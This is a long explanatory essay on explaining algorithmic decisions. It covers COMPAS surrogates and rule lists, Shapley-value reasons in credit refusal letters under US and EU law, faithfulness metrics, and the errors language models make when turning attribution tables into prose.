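ProPublica's regression imitated COMPAS only roughly, but a closer imitation wouldn't necessarily describe its reasoning more accurately. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can agree with a model on every case and still use a different feature. Suppose that in some county, the people who have missed a court date are exactly the people who have been in jail. One model flags people who have missed a court date, and its surrogate flags people who have been in jail. The two agree on every defendant in the records. Someone would have to run both on a made-up defendant who missed a court date but was never jailed to find the difference.

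Real features overlap less neatly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version that allows for errors. Suppose the best simple surrogate disagrees with the original model on 1% of cases, and a complex model that may not use race disagrees with the original on 2%. Suppose also that barring race from a simple surrogate of this second model raises its disagreement with that model by 0.5 percentage points. Then some simple surrogate never mentions race and disagrees with the original on at most 1 + 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 5.5% of cases, so an auditor who required only 90% agreement would accept it.

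In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, surrogates that hid a model's use of race and gender led most of the law students who saw them to trust the model. The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and past failures to appear in court. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers then built a model that used race and gender but left out prior jail terms and failures to appear. One of its rules rated black men who did not pay rent as risky, and it had no such rule for anyone else.

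Each student saw one version, chosen at random. Two surrogates hid race and gender, and a third included them along with the students' favourite features, which the model did not use. This third surrogate agreed with the model on 98.9% of cases, slightly more than the other two, but only 10% of the students who saw it would have deployed the model, about the same share as among those who saw the model itself. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

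A warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, did not prevent the mistake. Six other students could use interactive software to query the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the interactive design is sensible because it lets readers ask about the feature that worries them.

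### Three rules that replace the summary

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took another approach, which was to find a model short enough to print in full. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list from the Broward data:

1. If the defendant is 18–20 and male, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
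3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The list is the complete model, so it passes a round-trip test perfectly. Anyone who has the list can rebuild the model exactly, work out any defendant's prediction by hand, and say what would have changed it. For example, a 20-year-old man with no record would get the opposite prediction if he were a woman or a year older.

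CORELS ran ten times, each time learning from nine tenths of the defendants and making predictions for the rest. Seven runs gave this list or one very like it, and three added a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points from run to run, so this difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests, beat CORELS by a statistically significant margin. None of these methods predicts well, since always predicting no new arrest would be right about 55% of the time.

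Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, got a similar result with a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. They also asked 400 people online to make predictions from short descriptions of real defendants, and these people averaged 62%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Dressel and Farid repeatedly trained their two-feature model on 80% of the defendants and tested it on the other 20%, so equivant was wrong to object that they had probably built and tested it on the same people, which would have inflated its accuracy. The company's complaint that nobody had checked the model on an outside sample is fairer, because all the defendants came from one county.

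#### How CORELS searches

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. In the Broward experiments the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth including only if it corrected the predictions for more than 0.5% of the defendants.

There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and drops any opening that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong. CORELS minimizes the error rate plus 0.005 per rule, which for this list is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. It then considers a pair of opening rules that already get 34% of all cases wrong. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two did not match, so they can't undo these errors. The sum for every list with this opening is therefore at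 least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, and CORELS can discard them all without checking them. With the 122 conditions available in the Broward data, that removes 120 three-rule lists, 14,280 four-rule lists and many longer ones.

CORELS also shortens the search by comparing any two openings that contain the same conditions in a different order. They match the same people, so it keeps only the more accurate of the two. It drops any rule that applies to too few people to offset the penalty for adding it. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, it usually found the best list within seconds and finished ruling out the alternatives within about ten minutes.

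The result comes with a proof that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower penalized error on the training data. The proof does not guarantee the best predictions for new defendants or show that other kinds of model would do worse, and it covers only the age brackets the researchers chose and one penalty size. Angelino and colleagues add that the lists are unsuitable for making policy, because they are not causal and ignore the different harms of jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone dangerous.

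#### What the list leaves open about COMPAS

The rule list is a complete description of itself, but it doesn't describe COMPAS. CORELS learned from new arrests and never tried to imitate the scores. Two models that are each right 66% of the time could, in principle, disagree about as many as 68% of defendants, if they never made a mistake about the same person. So "COMPAS really just looks at age and prior offences" does not follow from the tie in accuracy. Rudin and colleagues in fact found only a weak link between the scores and criminal history, on which two of the three rules depend. (When they counted arrests instead of charges, the link looked somewhat clearer.)

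The list's errors also have racial gaps similar to those of COMPAS, but anyone can see where the gaps come from. The rules count youth and prior offences against a defendant, and black defendants in the data are younger than white defendants and have more prior offences, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. People can argue about whether a court should use those two features.

A visible calculation also makes it easier to correct mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He found the error but could not show that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. In California, a typing error in a much simpler scoring system led to the release of a man who then killed a bystander. But when a formula is published, anyone who finds such an error can recalculate the score.

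### When a simple model is likely to exist

A Rashomon set is the collection of models that predict a given outcome almost equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Broward data appear to have a large Rashomon set, since a three-rule list, a two-feature regression, a random forest and COMPAS all perform about equally well.

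Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), argue that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best, is likely to contain a simple model. As a rough illustration, if 1% of all models were in this set and 300 simple models were scattered at random among all the models, the chance that at least one simple model was in the set would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real models are not scattered at random, so a simple model that is nearly as good as the best is plausible but not guaranteed.

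Randomness in the outcome tends to increase the number of models that predict almost as well as the best one. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends on many things that nobody recorded, such as who they meet and where the police patrol. A complex model can't predict those either, so it has little chance to predict better than a simple one. If the outcome depended exactly on a complicated combination of recorded features, fewer models would come close to the best, and the simple ones would probably not be among them.

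Recent comparisons support this for data in tables, with limits. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models, the family that includes the pneumonia model, with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a large neural network on millions of artificial datasets. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On such problems, a lender or hospital that insists on a readable model may sacrifice some accuracy.

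The case for simple models is much weaker for images and text, where a single feature, such as a pixel or a letter, means almost nothing. No known short rule list can translate a paragraph or write a working program.

### Must an explanation of an opaque model be wrong?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong about some cases. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

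This is a good argument against relying on surrogates, but "the same as the model" is an overstatement. The court-date example shows that a surrogate can match every recorded prediction and still be wrong about how the model makes them. A statement can also be true of a model without reproducing it. "A larger card balance never raises the score" is correct about the loan model, though nobody could calculate a score from it. Rudin and colleagues' own work on COMPAS includes a partial explanation of this kind, describing how the scores fall with age without specifying the rest of the model.

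Some philosophers accept that explanations will contain falsehoods but think they can still be useful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as taking up no space and not attracting one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law still helps people understand why squeezing a gas raises its pressure, because the neglected details hardly matter at ordinary pressures. A simplified account of a machine learning model could help in the same way if it keeps only the details that make a difference.

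Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes a similar reply to Rudin but holds explanations to a stricter standard. Scientists know roughly when the gas law fails and can check whether a distortion is harmless for the question they are asking. Sullivan argues that explanations of AI models need the same kind of evaluation, and finds that leading methods do not yet meet this standard.

Whether ProPublica's regression misleads depends on what the reader wants to know. Sorting defendants into three age groups is a harmless simplification for someone asking whether young defendants score higher, which they do in both the regression and the reconstruction. But the regression can't be trusted on race, because the groups hide differences in age that are related to race. The bail surrogates were worse, since they left out the features that the law students cared about most.

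Rudin is right that these surrogates were wrong, though Fleisher and Sullivan rightly point out that some errors were not enough to make them misleading. But the defence of idealisation depends on someone being able to check which distortions are harmless. Outsiders could not do that for COMPAS, and Rudin's alternative was available with no measurable loss of accuracy. For this use, the rule list or something like it seems clearly better than any explanation of COMPAS that outsiders could write.

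A third option was for Northpointe to disclose the model. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) distinguishes models too complex for people to understand from models their designers conceal. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe described COMPAS in its reply as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed features. If so, the model belongs mainly to the concealed kind, and the company could end most of the dispute over what COMPAS uses by publishing the weights.

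## Four reasons in a credit refusal letter

American lenders can keep their formulas secret, as Northpointe does, but they must give reasons to the people they refuse. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns someone down must either state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and it also wanted the letters to teach applicants where they fell short.

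*Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary on these letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose link with creditworthiness is unclear, such as "age of automobile". There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

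The invented lender that blamed only the card balance would probably break these rules, because income accounted for 30 of the applicant's 65 missing points. A lawful letter could read "income; credit card balance". The applicant would then know that both counted, but still wouldn't know that they would be refused even after paying off the card.

### Recent changes in the law

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued guidance confirming that lenders who use complex algorithms must give applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. It withdrew this in May 2025, along with much other guidance. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the Act and the official commentary still stand, and that neither has an exception for complicated models.

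In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the National Law Review, the main change was to end liability under the regulation for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. The amendments did not change the duty to give reasons.

A Colorado act signed in May 2026 adds a state duty for companies whose automated tools materially influence important decisions, including lending. From January 1, 2027, they will have 30 days to send anyone they refuse a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The state adopted detailed rules on November 19. The National Law Review (2026) reports that a federal credit notice will suffice if it also meets the state's requirements.

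It is less clear when the act will be enforced. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could block the act, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) notes. A federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, following a joint motion described in Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The state has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise is not binding.

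European law requires a different kind of explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes how the model's output responds to changes in its inputs, whereas the American rule requires lenders to state only which factors counted.

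### How a lender computes the reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary lets the lender pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts any other method that gives similar results.

Both methods assume that each factor has a score of its own. In many machine learning models no such score exists, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a procedure for these models. They all worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. It has four steps:

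1. Choose a reference case that the lender would approve.
2. Start from the reference case and switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each switch.
3. Do this for every possible order of switching, and average the changes that belong to each feature. The average is the feature's Shapley value.
4. Put the features with the largest values in the letter.

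As a formula, the Shapley value of feature k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with k) − f(S) ]

n is the number of features, S is a set of features that the lender has switched before k, and |S| is the number of features in that set. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The term f(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference case's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. With three features there are six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after feature 2 and once after feature 3. For feature 1, the empty set and {2, 3} therefore each get a weight of 1/3, and {2} and {3} each get 1/6.

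The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference case's. Ten features can be switched in more than 3.6 million orders, but there are only 1,024 combinations of switched and unswitched features, so a computer can calculate the values exactly. If the model only adds up a separate term for each feature, the order makes no difference, and each feature's Shapley value is the change in its term.

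Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Their lender refused anyone with more than a 25% chance of default, and one refused applicant had an 86% chance. The four largest contributions came from the number of accounts 30 days late (31% of the gap), the total amount overdue (29%), the age of the credit history (27%) and the number of accounts 60 days late (17%). If a letter listed these, three of its four reasons would be about late payment. Switching the late-payment features separately also makes the model score almost impossible applicants, such as someone with a large overdue sum and no late accounts.

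Nair and colleagues therefore switch closely related features together and give them one shared value. Late payment then accounts for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%. These add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances slightly lowered the risk. The grouped list is shorter and better, but the lender had to decide which features to group.

### The reference case can change the first reason

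Imagine a lender that scores risk like this:

risk = 3 × delinquencies + 0.05 × utilisation

A delinquency is a seriously late payment, and utilisation is the percentage of their credit limit that the applicant is using. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 3.5. An applicant with one delinquency and 80% utilisation has a risk of 3 + 4 = 7. The lender could compare this applicant with either of two people it would approve:

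| Reference case | Its risk | Contribution of delinquencies | Contribution of utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delinquencies, 50% utilisation | 2.5 | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 0.05 × (80 − 50) = 1.5 |
| One delinquency, 10% utilisation | 3.5 | 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 0.05 × (80 − 10) = 3.5 |

Both calculations are correct, but delinquencies are the main reason in the first comparison and not a reason in the second. If applicants in general resembled the first reference case and those who barely pass resembled the second, the two methods in the commentary would produce different main reasons, and the lender could lawfully use either method.

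Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often this happens in a more realistic setting. (Sudjianto also helped design the Wells Fargo procedure.) They simulated credit records and trained a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by their similarity to the applicant in the model's trees. Switching between these two ways of choosing the 50 changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, although their records and the model stayed the same. Replacing the model with the true odds of default, known from the simulation, changed it for only about 7%.

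They picked out one applicant for whom the switch was especially large. The contributions are in the same units as the pneumonia model's score, where one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

| | Applicant | 50 random people who just passed | 50 similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have been 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Average age of oldest account | 24.5 years | 6.8 years | 15.1 years |
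| Contribution of delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history length | | 0.40 | 0.00 |

This applicant stands out for late payments when compared with random people who narrowly passed, but for using more of their credit when compared with people who had also paid late. Even after choosing a comparison group, the letter writer can't tell from a single contribution for "card borrowing" whether to name the balance, the limit or the ratio between them.

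The last row of the table shows a worse problem. In the random comparison, the second reason is the length of the credit history, and the lender may write just that. An applicant would surely think their history was too short. In fact they had held credit for 24 years, much longer than the people in the comparison, and the model counted this against them. Sudjianto and Burakov had built a pattern into the simulation in which newer borrowers with high utilisation were safer than established ones, so the case is not evidence about real borrowers. But it shows that a lender can name the right factor and still leave the applicant believing the opposite of the truth about it.

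Nair and colleagues say lenders commonly compare the applicant with someone who has the best or nearly the best value of every feature. They find a typical value, such as the median, more reasonable. They also consider the approved case closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest changes needed but differs from one applicant to the next and may be hard to explain to customers. Their illustration used a strong applicant with a 1.6% chance of default, far below the 25% cut-off. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the cut-off, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. This is a good argument against using an ideal customer as the reference, but it doesn't settle Sudjianto and Burakov's case, where both groups were close to the cut-off. There the lender could at least tell the applicant who was in the comparison,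 though the commentary does not require this.

### Features that count only in combination

Interactions between features can make their scores misleading even when everyone agrees on the reference case. Let a and b be two warning signs, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let risk = 4ab. The applicant has both signs and the reference case has neither. If the lender starts from the reference case and switches a to 1 first, the risk stays at 0, then rises to 4 when b is switched. In the other order, b adds nothing and a adds 4. Averaging the two orders gives each sign 2 points, even though the applicant could remove all 4 by fixing either one.

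Two other rules give the same applicant the same risk and the same Shapley values:

| Rule | Applicant's risk | Shapley value of each sign | Risk removed by fixing one sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points for each sign | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 points only if both signs are present | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 points if either sign is present | 4 | 2 | 0 |

An applicant who knew both Shapley values exactly could not tell whether fixing one problem would remove all of the risk, half of it or none.

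Dividing points between features that act together can also keep the most useful reason out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 points, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency separately adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Splitting the 4 points equally gives the first two features 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either feature named in the letter. If a clerical error had made that figure wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

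A lender could rank features by the effect of changing each one alone, but under the third rule in the table both signs would score zero, and the letter would omit the only two causes of the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither ranking is right for every purpose. A lender that prefers Shapley values has to argue that dividing a joint effect among features matters more than telling applicants which change would help them most.

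### What attributions cannot reveal about a change

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers a much wider range of models. It builds on the problem in the example of the lender that deducted a flat 55 points for any large card balance. That attribution depended only on the scores at the applicant's balance and the reference balance, so the applicant couldn't tell from it whether a slightly smaller balance would help.

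Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with many features. If the type of model is flexible enough, then for any attribution to a feature and any pattern of behaviour close to the applicant's value of that feature, some model of that type has both. When someone relies on attributions alone to decide whether more of a feature would raise or lower the score, their success rate on models where it raises the score and their success rate on models where it lowers it add up to at most 100% in the worst case. Tossing a coin does equally well, with 50% for each, and so does always giving the same answer.

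Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They drew curves at random from a one-feature family too simple for the theorem to cover. The attribution still had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. In experiments with neural networks, they changed one feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. SHAP's values were close to useless for predicting which direction would raise the output. On simple data in tables, methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did better. On images, every method they tried did about as well as guessing.

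Shapley values can still divide up the gap correctly under the theorem, as 3 and 1.5 do in the delinquency example. The theorem also exempts linear models and does not rule out other methods. For any smooth model, the slope at the applicant's own values is enough to predict the effect of very small changes to them. For larger changes, the lender can run the model again, though the applicant can't simply do so. A few more runs add little work for a lender that has already run its model 1,024 times to compute Shapley values.

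### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

A lender or regulator might hope to avoid these arguments by scoring each explanation for faithfulness and keeping the best one. Researchers have invented many such scores. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity checks whether the attributions predict how far the score moves when someone changes the input.
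- Sufficiency checks whether the named features are enough to keep the score high when the others are removed.
- Comprehensiveness checks whether the score falls when the named features are removed.

Their proof uses an invented model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign four numbers, and each names the two features with the largest numbers:

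| Explanation | Numbers assigned | Features named | Average squared error of the numbers | Score with only the named features | Fall in score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Explanation A is best on infidelity because it predicts the effect of every single change without error. But the two features it names support a score of only 1 out of 20 by themselves. B's two features keep the score at 7, so B is best on sufficiency. C is best on comprehensiveness.

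Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three measures can disagree without two of them being wrong, because a list of features can mean different things about the model. It could mean that these features were enough to cause the refusal, or that the application would have done better without them. Someone has to decide what the letter means before anyone can test whether it is true.

They apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure by working out which test it implicitly optimizes for. Choosing the features with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to getting the best possible result on a version of another published measure, which checks whether replacing more of the named factors with the reference case's values goes with a larger fall in the score. A bank that graded its letters this way would therefore always give them the highest possible grade. That grade couldn't be used to tell whether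 the bank had chosen a sensible reference case or treated joint effects in a way that helps applicants.

### Acting on the reasons

Most people who get a refusal letter want to know what to do next. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what must be true for a short list of features to help them.

The first assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to an action a person can take. An applicant whose letter lists "income" as a reason may move to a better-paid job, but that resets their length of employment. If the model also uses length of employment, the lender may refuse them again.

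The lender also needs a common scale to decide which feature is furthest from where it should be. If lenders base their scales on their own past applicants, one might count $5,000 of income as equal to a year of employment, while another might count $10,000. The two could then give the same person different reasons. Neither scale reflects how hard it would be for an applicant to increase their income or length of employment, which varies from person to person.

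A third assumption is that the applicant can treat the loan separately from the rest of their life. An applicant who stays in a job to build up length of employment might have to turn down another with better health insurance. The lender doesn't know about such trade-offs, and Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting enough personal information to find out would seriously invade applicants' privacy.

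The last assumptions are about the model. One is that it will stay much the same until the applicant tries again, although lenders retrain their models regularly. Another is that it responds to each feature in one direction. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that scores people with two to four years in their current job higher than people with five or more. An applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether they have been in their job too briefly or too long, and one who waits to improve their chances may wait too long. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving loans, so advice that leads to an expensive loan may be useless to someone who would accept only a cheap one.

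Any short list has these problems, including one that states exactly what would have changed the decision, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If the lender always mentions the easiest change, a counterfactual explanation may also hide a factor that counted heavily but that the applicant can't alter. Someone who suspects discrimination most needs to know about that factor. The American rule is vague, but it does forbid the lender to leave such a factor out.

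### The case for short reasons, and for simpler models

Lenders have sensible reasons to prefer a short list. Barocas and colleagues note that it lets a firm use as complex a model as it likes, protects trade secrets, makes the model harder to game and allows the firm to produce letters automatically. Giving applicants many different explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, could eventually reveal the whole model. A short list also helps applicants, because a list of everything a large model considers would overwhelm most of them.

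These are good arguments for keeping the letter short, but weak arguments for leaving it vague. Adding "too long" or "too short" to "length of credit history" takes two words and reveals very little about the formula. The commentary allows lenders to leave out the direction, which does no harm when everyone can guess it, as with missed payments. The omission is much harder to defend when the model can count the same feature for or against an applicant.

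Lenders can prevent some of these problems when they build the model. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model should be monotone wherever experts expect it, so that, for example, another missed payment can never lower the estimated risk. They trained one neural network with such constraints on six of its ten features and another without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the constrained network scored 0.797 on new cases and the unconstrained one 0.787, so the constraints did not lower the score in this test. However, the data were simulated to behave as the experts expected. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, a long credit history sometimes did go with higher risk. A constrained model there could not have treated the applicant's 24 years of credit as raising the risk in a comparison with newer borrowers, but it would have estimated some risks wrongly.

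Nair and colleagues also want the estimated risk to change smoothly. In models built from decision trees, like the one Sudjianto and Burakov used, it changes in jumps. Two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of a jump, and Nair and colleagues see no way to justify that to the applicant who is refused.

An additive model with no terms for pairs of features goes further and rules out all joint effects, so changing a feature back to the reference value removes exactly that feature's contribution. Kruschel and colleagues' comparison on 20 datasets suggests that this restriction often reduces accuracy only slightly.

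But the delinquency example was already additive, and its first reason still changed with the reference case. To avoid that, the lender has to tell the applicant something that doesn't depend on comparing them with other people. It could write, "With the same late payment, we would have approved you if you had been using 10% of your credit limit or less." This is true whichever reference case the lender prefers. The applicant can also tell from it that the late payment was not the whole problem, since someone with no delinquencies and 80% utilisation would have a risk of 4, and the lender would refuse them too.

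## Explanations written by a language model from a table or a formula

A refusal letter that lists "length of credit history" does not tell the applicant what was wrong with it. The lender could instead give the numbers behind the decision to a language model and ask for a readable paragraph. Many researchers now build systems in which one model makes a prediction, an attribution method such as SHAP produces a table of Shapley values for it, and a language model turns the table into prose.

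Some errors are already in the table. In the credit examples, the first reason could change with the reference case, and models with identical Shapley values could respond differently to the same change. A language model given only the table can't correct these errors, and it can add its own by misreporting a number or supplying a reason that isn't in the table. Researchers usually test these systems by comparing the prose with the table, so a paragraph with a perfect score may still be wrong about the model it describes.

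### The case for stories

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a list of features shows readers what influenced a prediction but not how those features fit together. Because people understand events more easily as stories, Cedro and Martens want explanations to have a beginning, a middle and an end, with connecting words and causes that lead to effects.

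In one of their examples, a model rates an applicant a good credit risk. Positive numbers in the table push the prediction towards bad risk:

| Feature | Applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | €3,632 | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | Rents | −0.04 |
| Purpose | Car | −0.03 |
| Sex | Female | −0.03 |

Cedro and Martens present this table both as a list and as a story. The list starts with the prediction of good risk, then gives the credit amount as the most important feature, with a contribution of +0.13. Many readers would think the amount had helped the applicant, but it was the only one of the five features that counted against her. The story makes this clear by stating that the amount pushed towards bad risk and that the other four features outweighed it. Adding "for" or "against" to each line of the list could also have made this clear.

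The story also describes a sequence of steps, which the table doesn't contain because Shapley values average over all possible orders of the features. In the story, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, then the applicant's age reduces the concern, and renting reduces it further. A reader might think the model considered these features one at a time and revised its assessment after each.

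One of the measures Cedro and Martens propose for narrative quality favours texts whose sentences depend on their order. A program shuffles the sentences and checks how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. They expect lists to score low, because the sentences of a list make sense in any order. But contributions that add up can also go in any order, so in this respect a list reflects the table more closely than a narrative does.

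Cause-and-effect wording is less of a problem, as long as the effect is the prediction. "The amount pushed the prediction towards bad risk" describes the calculation, but a fluent writer can easily slip into "The large loan made her a riskier borrower", which is a claim about the world.

### How often the prose contradicts the table

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) measured the errors that a language model adds when it puts a table into words. The study used 20 predictions from each of five datasets, on students' exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. For each prediction, a language model from early 2025 received a table with every feature's Shapley value, its value in that case and its average value. The model had to explain the four most important features in at most ten sentences. Another language model then recorded what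 each explanation implied about the features, and a simple program compared these records with the table.

The texts gave the right value for 99.0% of features, the right direction for 95.8% and the right rank for 90.0%. Swapping two features counts as two rank errors. Each text covered four features, and 31 of the 100 texts had at least one error. About 17 of the 400 directions were backwards. He and Martens generated four sets of 100 texts and deliberately used the worst, to leave room for improvement, so 31% probably overstates how often this model's texts contain errors.

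The largest group of errors had no obvious cause. A few came from careless emphasis, as when a text listed four features in the correct order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". Some came from the checking model rather than the text. When a text called one effect "slight" and another "minor", it was unclear which was larger, and the checking model sometimes ranked them in the wrong order.

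One mistake in the student data is more worrying. According to the table, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance, as common sense would suggest. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model was just as surprising. If the researchers had relied on a language model prone to this mistake, they might have read that asthma raised the risk of death, and they would have had no reason to question the doctors about it. People who check a model most need to know about its odd patterns, which such a language model is most likely to replace with expected ones.

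Much of this can be fixed. He and Martens told a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which features had errors and had it rewrite the texts. After two revisions, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 3. The count started at 30 instead of 31 because the checking model read one text differently this time. But when they added another model to make the prose flow better, 25 or 28 texts still had errors after two revisions, depending on the version of the system. The added model sometimes suggested grouping similar features together, which changed their rank, or reversing a feature's direction to match common sense.

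The check also doesn't cover reasons that the language model makes up. In one football example, a team's 22 fouls had lowered a player's predicted chance of an award. The language model added that the fouls were "likely reflecting a lack of discipline that may have disrupted their rhythm". The table contained the number of fouls and its Shapley value, but nothing about discipline or rhythm. He and Martens counted this text as arguably faithful because its ranks, directions and values matched the table.

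Newer language models make fewer of the errors that the check covers. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used two recent models to explain predictions of diabetes and stroke. When they simply asked for an explanation, at least 99% of the directions matched the table, even when they specified that the reader was a patient.

The paper's own, more elaborate system did worse for patients. It plans each text for its audience, then writes and reviews it. For patients, it leaves out the numbers, avoids alarming language and moves up the list any features that a patient could change, such as weight. Only 69.8% of the directions in these texts matched the table. One draft listed all the top features as reasons for predicting a stroke, although high blood pressure and gender had both lowered this patient's score. The review step caught that mistake, but the overall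 figure suggests that others got through, or that many texts were too vague to convey a direction.

Musicco and colleagues nevertheless found that these texts were the most popular. Three other language models, acting as judges, ranked them the best for patients out of 14 versions. Five people without medical or technical training read six of the texts and, on average, rated their agreement that they understood the factors behind the prediction at 4.2 out of 5. Five people are too few to prove much, but both results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that ratings of an explanation measure how plausible it is.

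### Accurate texts that did not help

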